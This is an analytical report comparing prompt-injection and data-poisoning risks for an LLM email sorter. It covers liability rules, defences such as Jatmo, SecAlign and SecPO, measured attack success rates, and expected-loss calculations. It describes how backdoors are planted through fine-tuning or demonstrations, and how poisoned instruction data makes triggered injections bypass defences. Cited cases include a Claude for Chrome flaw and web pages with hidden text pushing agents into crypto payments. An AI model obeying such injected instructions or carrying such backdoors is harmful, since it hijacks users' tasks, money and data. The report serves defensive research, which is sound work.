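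Bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders to report security flaws, and their rules show which problems a developer accepts as its own. Gavish writes that Google's programme for AI products rewards researchers who find new indirect injection attacks. Google staff reproduce each flaw, check whether anyone has already reported it and assign it to an owner. When Google announced the programme in October 2025, it excluded complaints about what a model writes, such as offensive text, and directed them to the products' feedback channels. An injection that makes an assistant leak a user's email therefore fits the programme much better than one that only makes it write nonsense. A bounty does nothing for people the flaw has already harmed.

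Outsiders would find it much harder to report poisoned training data, because they cannot search a private corpus and strange behaviour by a finished model does not prove that somebody planted it.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security checklists, lists the two attacks as separate risks in the 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, with prompt injection first and "Data and Model Poisoning" fourth. The list is for people who build applications, so it makes them responsible for guarding against both. A deployer can take most of the suggested precautions against injection, such as restricting the model's privileges, marking outside content and requiring human approval for risky actions. OWASP concedes that nobody knows whether any method of prevention is foolproof. Against poisoning, it recommends tracking where data came from, vetting suppliers and watching for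 signs of poisoning during training. A company that fine-tunes a model can do all of this for its own archive, but a company that rents a finished model can do little beyond vetting the supplier.

The NIST taxonomy does not assign responsibility for the attacks to particular companies. It does suggest that application designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text, and limit what the model can do accordingly.

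### Design problem or defective model?

Many security researchers consider prompt injection mainly the deployer's problem. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang come close to this view when they point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Only the people who build an application decide whether it gets that access, and they know what each piece of text is for, which the model's developer cannot know in advance. For example, a refund request is ordinary in a customer's email, and only the company knows that customers must not choose their own label.

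However, the weakness is in the model, and no deployer can make the weights keep instructions and data apart. Developers can reduce the weakness by further training, which Google calls "model hardening". The attacks by Kurakin and colleagues showed that some developers have reduced it much more than others. A deployer who adds every sensible filter to a vulnerable model may still be more exposed than one who adds fewer filters to a resistant model.

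Whether the deployer or the developer is more responsible depends on the kind of harm. When the damage comes from an action, such as paying a refund, the deployer can usually prevent it more easily and reliably than anyone else, even if the model is defective, because it can check the order records before any money moves. When the damage comes from a misleading summary or bad advice, the deployer has nothing simple to check, and the developer's training matters much more. Gavish writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", so a developer can reasonably promise to make a model more resistant to it, but not immune. A deployer who knows this and still lets a model pay out money unchecked has a weak complaint against the developer.

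Often the same company makes the model and builds the product that uses it. Google makes the Gemini models and builds them into its mail and document software, so it cannot pass the problem to another company. Anthropic is in the same position with its browser assistant, Claude for Chrome. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in the assistant that the security firm Manifold Security reported in July 2026. Claude for Chrome listened for a user's click before running one of nine built-in tasks but did not check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's mail, documents and calendar. If the user had switched off confirmations, the assistant did this silently. A better model would not necessarily have helped, because the fault was in ordinary program code. The user had installed the other extension and switched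 off confirmations, but only Anthropic could repair the check.

### Poison that nobody downstream can inspect

The argument that the deployer should design around the weakness is less convincing for poisoned pretraining data. The company with the sorter cannot see the corpus, and if it rents the model it cannot scan the weights either. It can choose a reputable supplier, but it cannot know whether the model has been poisoned. Checking refunds against orders also limits the damage from a backdoor.

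Under the AI Act, though, the provider of a high-risk system would have to guard against tampering with the pre-trained components it uses. Its written agreement with the supplier is supposed to make this possible. The provider could ask for a record of data sources, the results of any backdoor scans, or access to the weights to run its own scans. But the agreement only has to reflect the state of the art, and nobody has yet shown that a scanner can rule out poisoning from the open web in a frontier model. The supplier might therefore satisfy the agreement without either side being any surer that the model has not been poisoned.

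Developers are better placed to prevent poisoning because they choose the training data and can rewrite or discard it, but even they may not recognise a poisoned document made of ordinary prose. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and nobody could have prevented the loss, the victim usually bears it under a negligence rule. Strict liability would put the loss on the developer, who can spread the cost over many customers and has the best opportunity to improve the filters.

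Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Open models are at risk because developers who give away the weights earn nothing from each user that could cover claims. The European directive exempts free software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such a model into its own product can still be liable for the result. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill applies only to catastrophic harms, so it would not cover a misfiled refund.

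Fine-tuning makes it even harder to assign responsibility. A separate model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party has "substantially altered" the model, and would let courts hold several companies in the chain jointly liable. In build (b), the company changes the model's weights to suit a new job, so the developer might argue that the company had become the manufacturer, even if the backdoor was there before the company began fine-tuning.

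Under the European Union's directive, a company that substantially modifies a product and puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part that its modification did not affect, such as the brakes of a car to which it fitted new tyres. Fine-tuning can change many weights at once, which makes it hard to identify an unaffected part. The company's best evidence would be a test showing that the original model makes the same mistake with the same input. It can run that test only if it has kept the input and can still get the original model, which a developer that rents out models may have withdrawn by then.

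## Does choosing between prompting and fine-tuning trade one risk for the other?

The company with the email sorter still has to choose between prompting, as in build (a), and fine-tuning, as in builds (b) and (c). Whether that choice trades one risk for the other depends mostly on which model the company starts from.

### A model that never learned to take orders

Build (c) follows *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023), a defence against prompt injection. *Jatmo* attributes prompt injection to instructions and data sharing a channel, and to instruction tuning, which teaches a model to obey instructions wherever they appear. An ordinary application computes M(P + D), where M is an instruction-tuned model, P is the developer's prompt and D is the data. Jatmo computes F(D), where F is a base model fine-tuned on that one task. F needs no prompt and has not been trained to look for instructions.

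To make F, a developer collects sample inputs, has an instruction-tuned "teacher" model answer each one with the prompt attached, and fine-tunes the base model on the resulting pairs. An injection could hijack the teacher, but the teacher reads only harmless inputs. With 400 or fewer examples per task, F's answers came within 2% of the teacher's quality on seven tasks, including translation, summarising reviews and detecting toxic comments.

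For each task, Piet and colleagues placed 13 injections at the start, in the middle or at the end of the input. An attack succeeded if the model's whole answer was the word specified in the injection. The best attacks worked 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. Across all attacks on the Jatmo models, only two of 23,400 attempts succeeded.

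That test was easier than a real attack. Ten of the 13 injections came from a public competition, and the team had chosen them because they worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Nobody revised them after seeing how a Jatmo model responded.

In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (December 2025), Suri and McCrae tried a more systematic attack. They fine-tuned three base models to summarise product reviews, using 1,500 examples, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same data for comparison. They generated the injections with an adapted version of HOUYI, a program that recombines and rewords attacks to find ones that work. Seventy-two injections contained an instruction to add a certain word to the summary, and another 72 contained an instruction to reveal the date.

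| Fine-tuned model | Added the word | Revealed the date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion weights (base) | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights (base) | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion weights (base) | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Starting from a base model helps a good deal but doesn't make a model immune. Even at a 5.6% success rate, four of the 72 injections worked, and an attacker needs only one. Suri and McCrae suggest that base models learn to follow instructions to some extent from the tutorials and how-to pages in their pretraining data. Injections that mentioned programming sometimes made a model abandon the summary and write code, and some injections in other languages also worked.

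They also found that the models that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack. This rests on four models, and the measure of quality was overlap with summaries written by GPT-3.5, which favours GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the pattern is real, build (c) would lose some of its advantage as base models improve. The base models in the test date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones were probably trained on many more chatbot conversations from the web, which could make them more likely to follow instructions.

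A customer may be able to mislead build (c) without giving it an instruction. Piet and colleagues note that Jatmo does not defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs worded so that a model misjudges them. Fine-tuning teaches the sorter which phrases usually go with refunds, so a customer can fill a complaint with those phrases.

### Fine-tuning a model that already follows instructions

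Build (b) also has the task in its weights, but it starts from an instruction-tuned model. Piet and colleagues expected this kind of fine-tuning to give no protection, because the model could already interpret many different tasks, but they did not test it. Suri and McCrae came close to testing it directly. Their GPT-3.5-Turbo model followed all 144 injections after training on the same reviews as the base models.

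This is probably because ordinary training examples don't teach the model to ignore orders in the text it processes. The company's archive contains refund requests and complaints with correct labels, but probably few emails, if any, in which a customer gives the sorter an order and the label shows that the sorter should ignore it. The model learns to sort emails but still obeys orders in them.

This evidence comes from one old model that is much larger than the base models it was compared with, so size may explain part of the gap. Suri and McCrae also did not report how GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved without the fine-tuning, so their test cannot show whether the training helped slightly or not at all.

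Fine-tuning may even weaken protections the developer built in. Li, Liu and colleagues found that entirely harmless training examples can damage the safety training of instruction-tuned models (*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, 2026). *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that gave unsafe or privacy-violating answers after fine-tuning on data that was appropriate in its original setting. Checking each example separately may therefore miss the problem. These results concern harmful answers, not injections.

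### Teaching a general model to tell instructions from data

Developers can also keep a model general and train it to ignore instructions that appear in the wrong place. The company could then use that model in build (a).

Three methods train a model to treat instructions differently depending on their source. StruQ puts untrusted text in its own type of message and trains the model to answer only the real instruction. SecAlign also shows the model the answer it should avoid. An instruction hierarchy ranks text by its source, so that a developer's instruction outranks one in a web page.

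Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give an example of a SecAlign training case. The user asks for a recipe for a named dish. The data field contains the word "omelette" and an unrelated question about the origins of yoga. The wanted answer is an omelette recipe, and the unwanted one is about yoga. SecAlign trains on many such pairs with DPO (preference training), by minimising

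loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here x is the input with the injection, y⁺ the wanted answer and y⁻ the unwanted one. The model in training gives an answer the probability π, and the original model gives it π₀. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the differences count. The loss falls as training makes the recipe more likely and the yoga answer less likely than under the original model.

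SecAlign's training data always put the injected question at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever came last. When an agent's last message was the user's own request, the model sometimes returned an empty answer. A version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained this way completed 15.5% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a public test of agents that handle things like email, banking and travel. Putting about half of the injections at the beginning raised this to 84.5%. The improved version, Meta-SecAlign, cut the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%.

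Meta-SecAlign did much worse against attackers who revise their text. In *SecPO*, a later paper with the same first author, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3.6-27B and gave an attacker 800 tries on each AgentDojo task. The attacker succeeded on 78.8% of the tasks.

They blame two things. The first is the π₀ in the formula, because it ties the new model to the way the original behaves when it reads an injection, and the original obeys it. An ideal model would treat the attacked input exactly as the original treats the same input without the injection:

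π_ideal(· | x) = π₀(· | x_clean)

The trainer made x by adding an injection to x_clean, so both inputs are available. SecPO replaces π₀(· | x) in the loss with π₀(· | x_clean). Each training example still pushes the weights in the same direction, but more strongly when the injection had swayed the original model.

The second problem was that Meta-SecAlign had been trained on weak, fixed injections. SecPO uses adversarial training, in which an attacking program searches for strong injections, keeping the best of 240 candidates each time, and the model trains on the results. With both changes, the attacker's success rate within 800 tries fell from 78.8% to 8.8%, or about one task in eleven, and the model did about as well as before on nine tests of ordinary ability. Against the most successful of three kinds of revised attack, the rate was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

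### Does more attack training backfire?

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a report from November 2026, seemed to suggest the opposite. It said that agents retrained on a larger collection of injections were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The research it described, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used two programs that learn to write injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

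The team then trained models on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and attacked them in three new ways on 40 other tasks. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's injections | Trained on PISmith's injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
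| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |

Only the first row shows a large difference, 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other rows, the difference is one or two tasks out of 40. The table also compares two kinds of attack training, so it does not show that a model is better off without it. According to Zorz, the team chose 40 hard cases, tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

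He and colleagues think the problem was repetition. An attacking program that finds one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can collect thousands of reworded copies of it. They had a language model describe how each injection worked, then checked how well those descriptions accounted for attacks the programs had never produced. For both programs, the descriptions soon stopped accounting for more of these attacks. When they rewarded the attacking program for finding new tricks, it collected 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and the models trained on them were the hardest to hijack in all four settings. This counts against the idea that more training data is harmful in itself.

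Training a model on attacks can also make it less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.21% of harmless AgentDojo tasks before training and 15.46% after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's injections. He et al. avoided this loss by training the model to check, before it acts, whether the text it has just read contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The model then completed 41.24% of the tasks.

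### How well current models resist

The same paper measured other people's defences on the 40 hard tasks, with about 250 tries per task. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with an instruction hierarchy, was hijacked on 92.5% of them by the stronger of two attacks. Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B was hijacked on only 12.5%, compared with 78.8% in the SecPO paper. The lower figure is largely due to the model itself, because the attack succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks when Llama had no extra defence. The attacker was also weaker and had fewer tries than in the SecPO paper.

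*RAISED* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B already had low injection rates on AgentDojo before any extra training. But across the models in *INFUSE* (2026), injections compromised an average of 19.6% of attacked agent runs. One of the lowest figures, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is weak evidence of resistance because a spending cap had cut those runs short. GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and often treated the injected instructions as part of the job, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have missed the attack.

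For build (a), then, the choice of model matters more than the decision to put the task in a prompt. How the company assembles the context also matters. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues assume that the application puts untrusted text in the message type reserved for it. If the engineers paste the email into the same message as their own instructions, the model loses the signal it was trained to use.

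### What a prompt removes, and what it leaves

Build (a) does remove the risk of poisoned fine-tuning data. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced the attacker's result on the target task 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models. For 11 of the 12, the most successful variant exceeded 70%. The models behaved normally on other tasks and scored within one percentage point of the originals on standard tests. The target was a writing task, so the rate for an email sorter could differ. A bigger archive would not necessarily help, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

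The temporary worker's false labels can still reach build (a) if the engineers take the prompt's demonstrations from the same archive. But a prompt may hold only eight demonstrations, which one careful person can check in a few minutes.

Build (a) keeps whatever was already in the model, including any pretraining poison of the kinds that survived post-training in experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues.

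### Backdoors that work through any prompt

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, tested whether a backdoor works when the attacker cannot predict the prompt, using models that are now old. Their attacker is a dishonest supplier who fine-tunes a pretrained model to add a backdoor, then passes the model on. The attacker chooses a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, a trigger and a wrong answer. The backdoor has to work however the customer words the prompt, and the model must still do everything else properly.

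To do this, the team fine-tuned the model on a mix of clean and triggered examples and penalized moving the weights far from their original values. The penalty helped the model keep its other abilities, although it still did worse on some tasks. The team then wrote 12 new prompts for judging reviews, with different layouts and label names. In the largest model, GPT-J with 6 billion weights, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with every prompt. It was less consistent in smaller models.

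More accurate prompts made the backdoor more effective. Developers usually try several prompts and keep the most accurate, and Kandpal and colleagues found that for each model this prompt also had nearly the highest attack success rate. A prompt that helps the model recognise the task probably also helps it recognise that this is the task with the planted behaviour.

Customers who had the weights could remove the backdoor with as few as 500 steps of clean training on ordinary text, compared with about 400,000 steps for the original pretraining. Customers who could only write prompts had no reliable remedy. They could weaken the backdoor with correctly labeled demonstrations that contained the trigger, but they would have to know the trigger, and the demonstrations worked less well in larger models.

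In this case prompting keeps a poisoning risk that fine-tuning might remove, the opposite of the supposed trade. But it would be unwise to rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. The backdoor in these experiments came from a short round of fine-tuning, whereas clean fine-tuning made Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor much more active. Fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled emails would also probably be less effective at removing a backdoor than 500 steps on varied text.

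### Poison that makes an injection succeed

An attacker can also combine the two attacks, which the idea of a trade leaves out. Some research uses poisoned training data to make a later injection work.

*Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) describes an early attack that combines the two threats. The attacker poisons part of the post-training data so that the finished model is generally more likely to follow injected instructions. Poisoning 10% of one such dataset, which is a lot for an outsider to control, raised the success rate of a standard injection against Llama-3-8B-Instruct by an average of 33 percentage points, while scores on ordinary tests stayed about the same.

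Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, needed less and got a stronger effect. They poisoned 2% of 100,000 instruction-tuning examples, which taught three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to obey any instruction marked with a trigger. To simulate a careful developer, they then trained the models with StruQ or SecAlign on about 20,000 clean examples.

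The defences worked against ordinary injections but not against those marked with the trigger. In a test where the attacker wanted the model to pass on a phishing message, the best of five standard injections succeeded at most 39.4% of the time after StruQ and 0.4% after SecAlign. Injections marked with the trigger succeeded between 96.4% and 100% of the time after either defence. The defensive training had included many injections for the models to ignore, but none with the trigger, so it had not trained them to drop the planted rule. The instructions in the poisoned examples were harmless requests, so a filter for harmful content would not flag them.

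The attacker still has to get the trigger into the context, but a customer writing to the sorter can easily do that. Builds (a) and (b) would both be vulnerable if a supplier had trained their model on such data. Build (c) starts from a base model that has had no instruction tuning, so poisoned instruction-tuning data cannot affect it, although poisoned pretraining data can.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024. For the prompted build, the result means that a supplier's low injection rate measures ordinary attacks and may not reflect the risk from an attacker who helped write the training data.

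### The same bad examples as prompt and as training data

The fairest comparison would give the same model the same malicious examples in two separate tests, once in the context and once through fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues did this with benign facts, but the evidence for malicious examples is mostly indirect.

Two older experiments are comparable because both used GPT-J to classify the same collection of film reviews. Kandpal and colleagues trained a backdoor into the weights, and reviews containing the trigger got the attacker's label more than 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues instead put a trigger sentence in some of the prompt's demonstrations, and their attack succeeded 98.35% of the time with no training. Accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 90.94% to 90.28%. A few poisoned demonstrations can therefore do about as much damage to one task as a poisoned fine-tuning run.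 But the triggers differed, and the two attacks require very different access because Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole prompt.

*ELBA-Bench* (2025) tests backdoor attacks through fine-tuning and through the context in one framework. Attacks that fine-tune a small part of the weights did best on classification, and their effects carried over to other datasets. Attacks through the context improved when the attacker optimised the trigger and chose demonstrations that suited the task.

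Narrow bad examples can also spoil a model's behaviour more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning. A model trained to give risky financial advice, for instance, might start to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to money. Researchers later saw the effect with examples that were only in the context.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of dangerous advice at a time, taken from datasets built to study the effect. They presented the advice either as demonstrations of how the assistant answers or as documents to consult, then asked the model 64 broader questions. The rate of misaligned answers was higher with demonstrations than with documents, by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 points for advice about extreme sports. As documents, the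 advice led to misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

The model seems to react to the suggestion that it should continue in the same way. When the researchers presented the financial advice as a log of the assistant's earlier answers, the share of misaligned answers was 3.9%, and it rose to 52.3% when they also asked the model to keep to the pattern. When the advice was presented as documents, the same request raised the share from 0% to 68.0%. An attacker who can place only a document in the context would therefore also have to get the model to obey such a request, which is a prompt injection. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps, and several other leading models showed none.

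Misbehaviour after fine-tuning is also uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly from its activations before the training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that, across 12 settings, the training consistently affected answers less the further a question lay from the training examples in the model's internal representation.

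So narrow bad examples can cause wider misbehaviour whether they are in the prompt or the fine-tuning data, at least in some models, but these experiments don't show which effect is larger. Wider misbehaviour would hardly show in a sorter that can only output one of three labels. It matters more if the company uses the same fine-tuned model to write replies.

### The three builds side by side

The table separates poison in the company's own data from poison that comes with the model, because the choice of build affects them differently. "Tested" means an experiment supports the entry, though none of the experiments used an email sorter. "Argued" means the entry follows from how the build works.

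| Build | Instruction in a customer's email | Poison in the company's labelled emails | Poison that comes with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Prompted, instruction-tuned | Exposed, by an amount that depends on the model. Tested: 19.6% of agent runs on average in *INFUSE*; 8.8% of tasks within 800 tries after SecPO | No training set to poison. Argued. Bad demonstrations can still mislead it. Tested on old models | Remains. Tested by Kandpal and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion weights |
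| (b) Fine-tuned, instruction-tuned | Probably as exposed as (a). Tested on one old model: 100% | Exposed. Tested: 38.8% on average with ten bad examples | May weaken or grow stronger. Tested, with conflicting results |
| (c) Fine-tuned base model | Much less exposed, but not immune. Tested on small, old models: 9.7% to 25.0% | Exposed. Tested where the attacker ran the training; otherwise argued | Exposed to pretraining poison but not to poisoned instruction tuning. Argued |

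A company that moves from (b) to (a) gives up little. It removes the labelled archive as a target, and it probably already faced the injection risk that comes with (a). Moving from (c) to (a) is closer to a real trade, because build (c) resists injected instructions better than an ordinary instruction-tuned model. How much resistance the company would lose depends on whether a hardened model in build (a) can match a current base model in build (c), and the tests of build (c) all used models that are at least two years old.

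## How do the two risks compare over a whole deployment?

A company that receives 5,000 emails a day sorts a million of them in 200 days. Injected instructions may cause some of those emails to be mislabeled, and poisoned training data may cause others to be. A short calculation can estimate how many errors to expect from each, but several of its inputs are guesses, so it is more useful for showing what the comparison depends on than for deciding which risk is larger.

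### Two formulas

For attacks through the context, the expected number of hijacked answers is

N × u × a × s

where N is the number of queries, u the share of them in which the model reads outside text, a the share of those that contain an attack, and s the attack's success rate. For a backdoor it is

P × N × t × r

where P is the probability that the model is poisoned at all, t the share of queries that contain the trigger, and r how often the model misbehaves when it does.

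| Input | Starting value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N, queries | 1,000,000 | Assumed: 200 days of the sorter |
| u, share reading outside text | 1 | Every email comes from outside |
| a, share of those with an attack | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| s, success of an attack | 1% | Assumed, but close to some published rates |
| t, share with the trigger | 0.1% | Assumed |
| r, success of the trigger | 50% | Measured in one small model |
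| P, chance that the model is poisoned | Unknown | Nobody has measured it |

With these values, 100 of the million emails carry an attack, and the model mislabels one of them. If the model has a backdoor, 1,000 emails contain the trigger, and the model mislabels 500 of them. In the sorter's case, the trigger would be that common if the temporary worker had chosen the address of a business partner who sends one in every thousand emails.

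The two risks are equal when

P = (u × a × s) / (t × r) = 0.000001 / 0.0005 = 0.2%.

The backdoor causes more expected errors than the injected emails if the chance that the model is poisoned is above one in 500, and fewer if it is below. N cancels out, so a busier company faces more errors of both kinds but has the same break-even point. The break-even point is low because, in this example, the trigger appears ten times as often as an attack and works fifty times as often.

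### Replacing the guesses

The nearest thing to a measurement of a is the count by Khodayari and colleagues, who confirmed injections on one page in 124,000 in Common Crawl. An agent that read 12 random pages per query would meet one in about 10,000 queries, which matches the starting value. But real queries don't lead to random pages. The injections were on only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, and they were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones. Even among popular domains, job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, so an agent that shops may meet more injections than one that reads the news.

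The count is also a lower bound, because the search covered only known English wordings. But only 10 pages tried to extract data, which is at most one crawled page in 120 million.

Khodayari and colleagues also measured s for these injections. Small models summarising the pages followed the injections in 4.2% of trials, and closed-source models did so in 0.6%. A closed-source model that reads one crawled page per query would encounter about eight injections per million queries and give about one hijacked answer per 20 million. The break-even P would fall to 0.01%.

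Skilled attackers succeed much more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition where 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic ran its own browser tests of Opus 4.5, in which the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts per environment. In those tests, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with its safeguards on.

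Newer models resist attacks better. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If the attempts were independent, a 2.0% success rate would mean about 0.13% per attempt. No attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. That is a good result, but if 2.3% of such scenarios were breakable, a test of 129 would still find none about one time in twenty.

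The product a × s should be calculated separately for each kind of attacker and then added up. The web's a should not be multiplied by the competition's s, because most of the people who put injections on the web were not trying as hard as the competitors. Nobody has counted the expert attacks, but if the million queries included one with an even chance of working, it would add 0.5 expected hijacks, ten times as many as all the crude injections together.

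The 50% for the backdoor is the single-try success rate of the largest command-line agent that Hu and colleagues trained, with the file path as trigger. The rate ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across three training runs, which moves the break-even P only from 0.27% to 0.16%. The choice of trigger matters much more. The rare string worked in 1.8% of tries, and it appears in a query only if the attacker puts it there. If attackers planted it as often as other attackers plant injections (t = a), a poisoned model would produce 1.8 wrong answers per million instead of 500, and P would have to reach 56% for the two risks to be equal.

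### When one success affects many answers

The starting case assumes that each successful hijack affects only one answer, which is reasonable for a sorter that keeps no record of the email. But an agent with a long-term memory may save the planted instruction. If each success affected 50 later answers, the one expected hijack would produce about 50 bad answers, and the break-even P would rise from 0.2% to 10%.

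Fifty is an assumption, but not an unrealistic one. Based on the MemoryDojo figures for the worst-affected memory system, about 12% of tasks go wrong in an affected sequence after a long harmless history. At that rate, it would take roughly 400 further tasks for 50 to go wrong. A busy agent might complete that many in a few weeks, if the effect didn't fade.

| Case | Hijacks per million queries, from the context | Errors per million if the model is poisoned | Break-even P |
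|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Crude injections at the web's measured rate, closed model | 0.05 | 500 | 0.01% |
| s as measured for Opus 5 (0.13%) | 0.13 | 500 | 0.03% |
| s as measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) | 8.5 | 500 | 1.7% |
| Each success affects 50 later answers | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| Backdoor with a planted rare string | 1 | 1.8 | 56% |

The break-even point moves by a factor of more than 5,000 between these rows, and every row is defensible for some product.

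### One target, many attempts

An average over a million queries is a poor measure of the risk to one chosen target, such as a finance director whose assistant reads the director's mail. If an attacker sends 200 malicious emails and the assistant reads 1,000 in all, a is 20% for this user and close to zero for everybody else. At s = 1%, the formula gives two expected hijacks. But the attacker probably needs only one, so the chance of at least one success is a better measure.

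VentureBeat reports attack success rates from the February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of working, the success rate would have passed 78% after about eight, so most of the other 192 attempts were made on cases that were hard to break.

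The same attacker could rely on a backdoor instead. Even if the trigger were certain to reach the director and work, the plan would succeed only if the model was poisoned, so the chance of success would be P. Against the safeguarded assistant, P would have to exceed 57% for the backdoor to be more likely to succeed than the emails. Emails are therefore the better choice for an attacker who wants to rob one person this month.

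The result is different where injections fail. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 injection attempts against the same model succeeded in a constrained coding environment. In such an environment, even a small P could make a backdoor the greater danger, particularly if the victim supplies the trigger, such as a file path.

### When a single failure is expensive

In July 2026 Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An agent with access to money can lose a lot in one answer, so the calculation has to include the size of the loss. If C is the average loss from a hijack through the context and B the average loss from a backdoor, the break-even point becomes

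P = (u × a × s × C) / (t × r × B).

If both attacks end in the same stolen payment, C equals B and the break-even P is still 0.2%, however large the payment is. The break-even changes only if one attack does more damage per success. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted might do more, because it runs a script that the attacker can rewrite, which could give the attacker control of the whole machine. If losing the machine cost ten times as much as one stolen payment, the break-even P would fall to 0.02%.

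Suppose an agent makes 10,000 supplier payments a year and a diverted payment costs €50,000. With the starting rates, the company can expect injections to divert 0.01 payments a year, an average loss of €500. A backdoor would divert about five payments, or €250,000, so at P = 0.2% the average loss is also €500. But injections give the company about a 1% chance of losing one payment in a given year, while poisoning gives it a 0.2% chance of losing around five. A small firm might survive losing one payment but not five.

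If a check against purchase orders stopped 95% of false payments, either average would fall to €25.

### Scattered failures and shared ones

The difference is much larger across many customers. If 1,000 companies use the same model for a million queries each, with the starting rates and P at 0.2%, either attack causes 1,000 wrong answers on average.

If the injections are independent, about 37% of companies see no hijacked answer in a year, 37% see one and 26% see two or more. The total across all companies will rarely be far from 1,000. With poisoned pretraining data, there is a 99.8% chance that no company is affected and a 0.2% chance that every company gets about 500 wrong answers, or half a million altogether. An insurer could cover injections much as it covers car accidents, but poisoning is more like an earthquake because it would affect all the insurer's customers at once.

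Context attacks can also be correlated if many systems read the same page. A success rate of 1% could mean that every malicious text works once in a hundred tries, or that one text in a hundred works nearly every time. In the second case, if the malicious text in all the attacked queries at the 1,000 companies came from one popular page, there would be a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of 100,000 hijacked answers, so the average would still be 1,000.

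The evidence is mixed on whether one text can work against many models. The competition organisers found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of 41 target behaviours and several families of models, so a single page could mislead products from different developers. But they also published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen and on none of the closed models. People do reuse their texts: Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and one appeared on 1,018 hosts. Of the pages for which they found an archived copy from a year earlier, about 66% already carried an injection then, so a text that started to work might stay in place for a long time.

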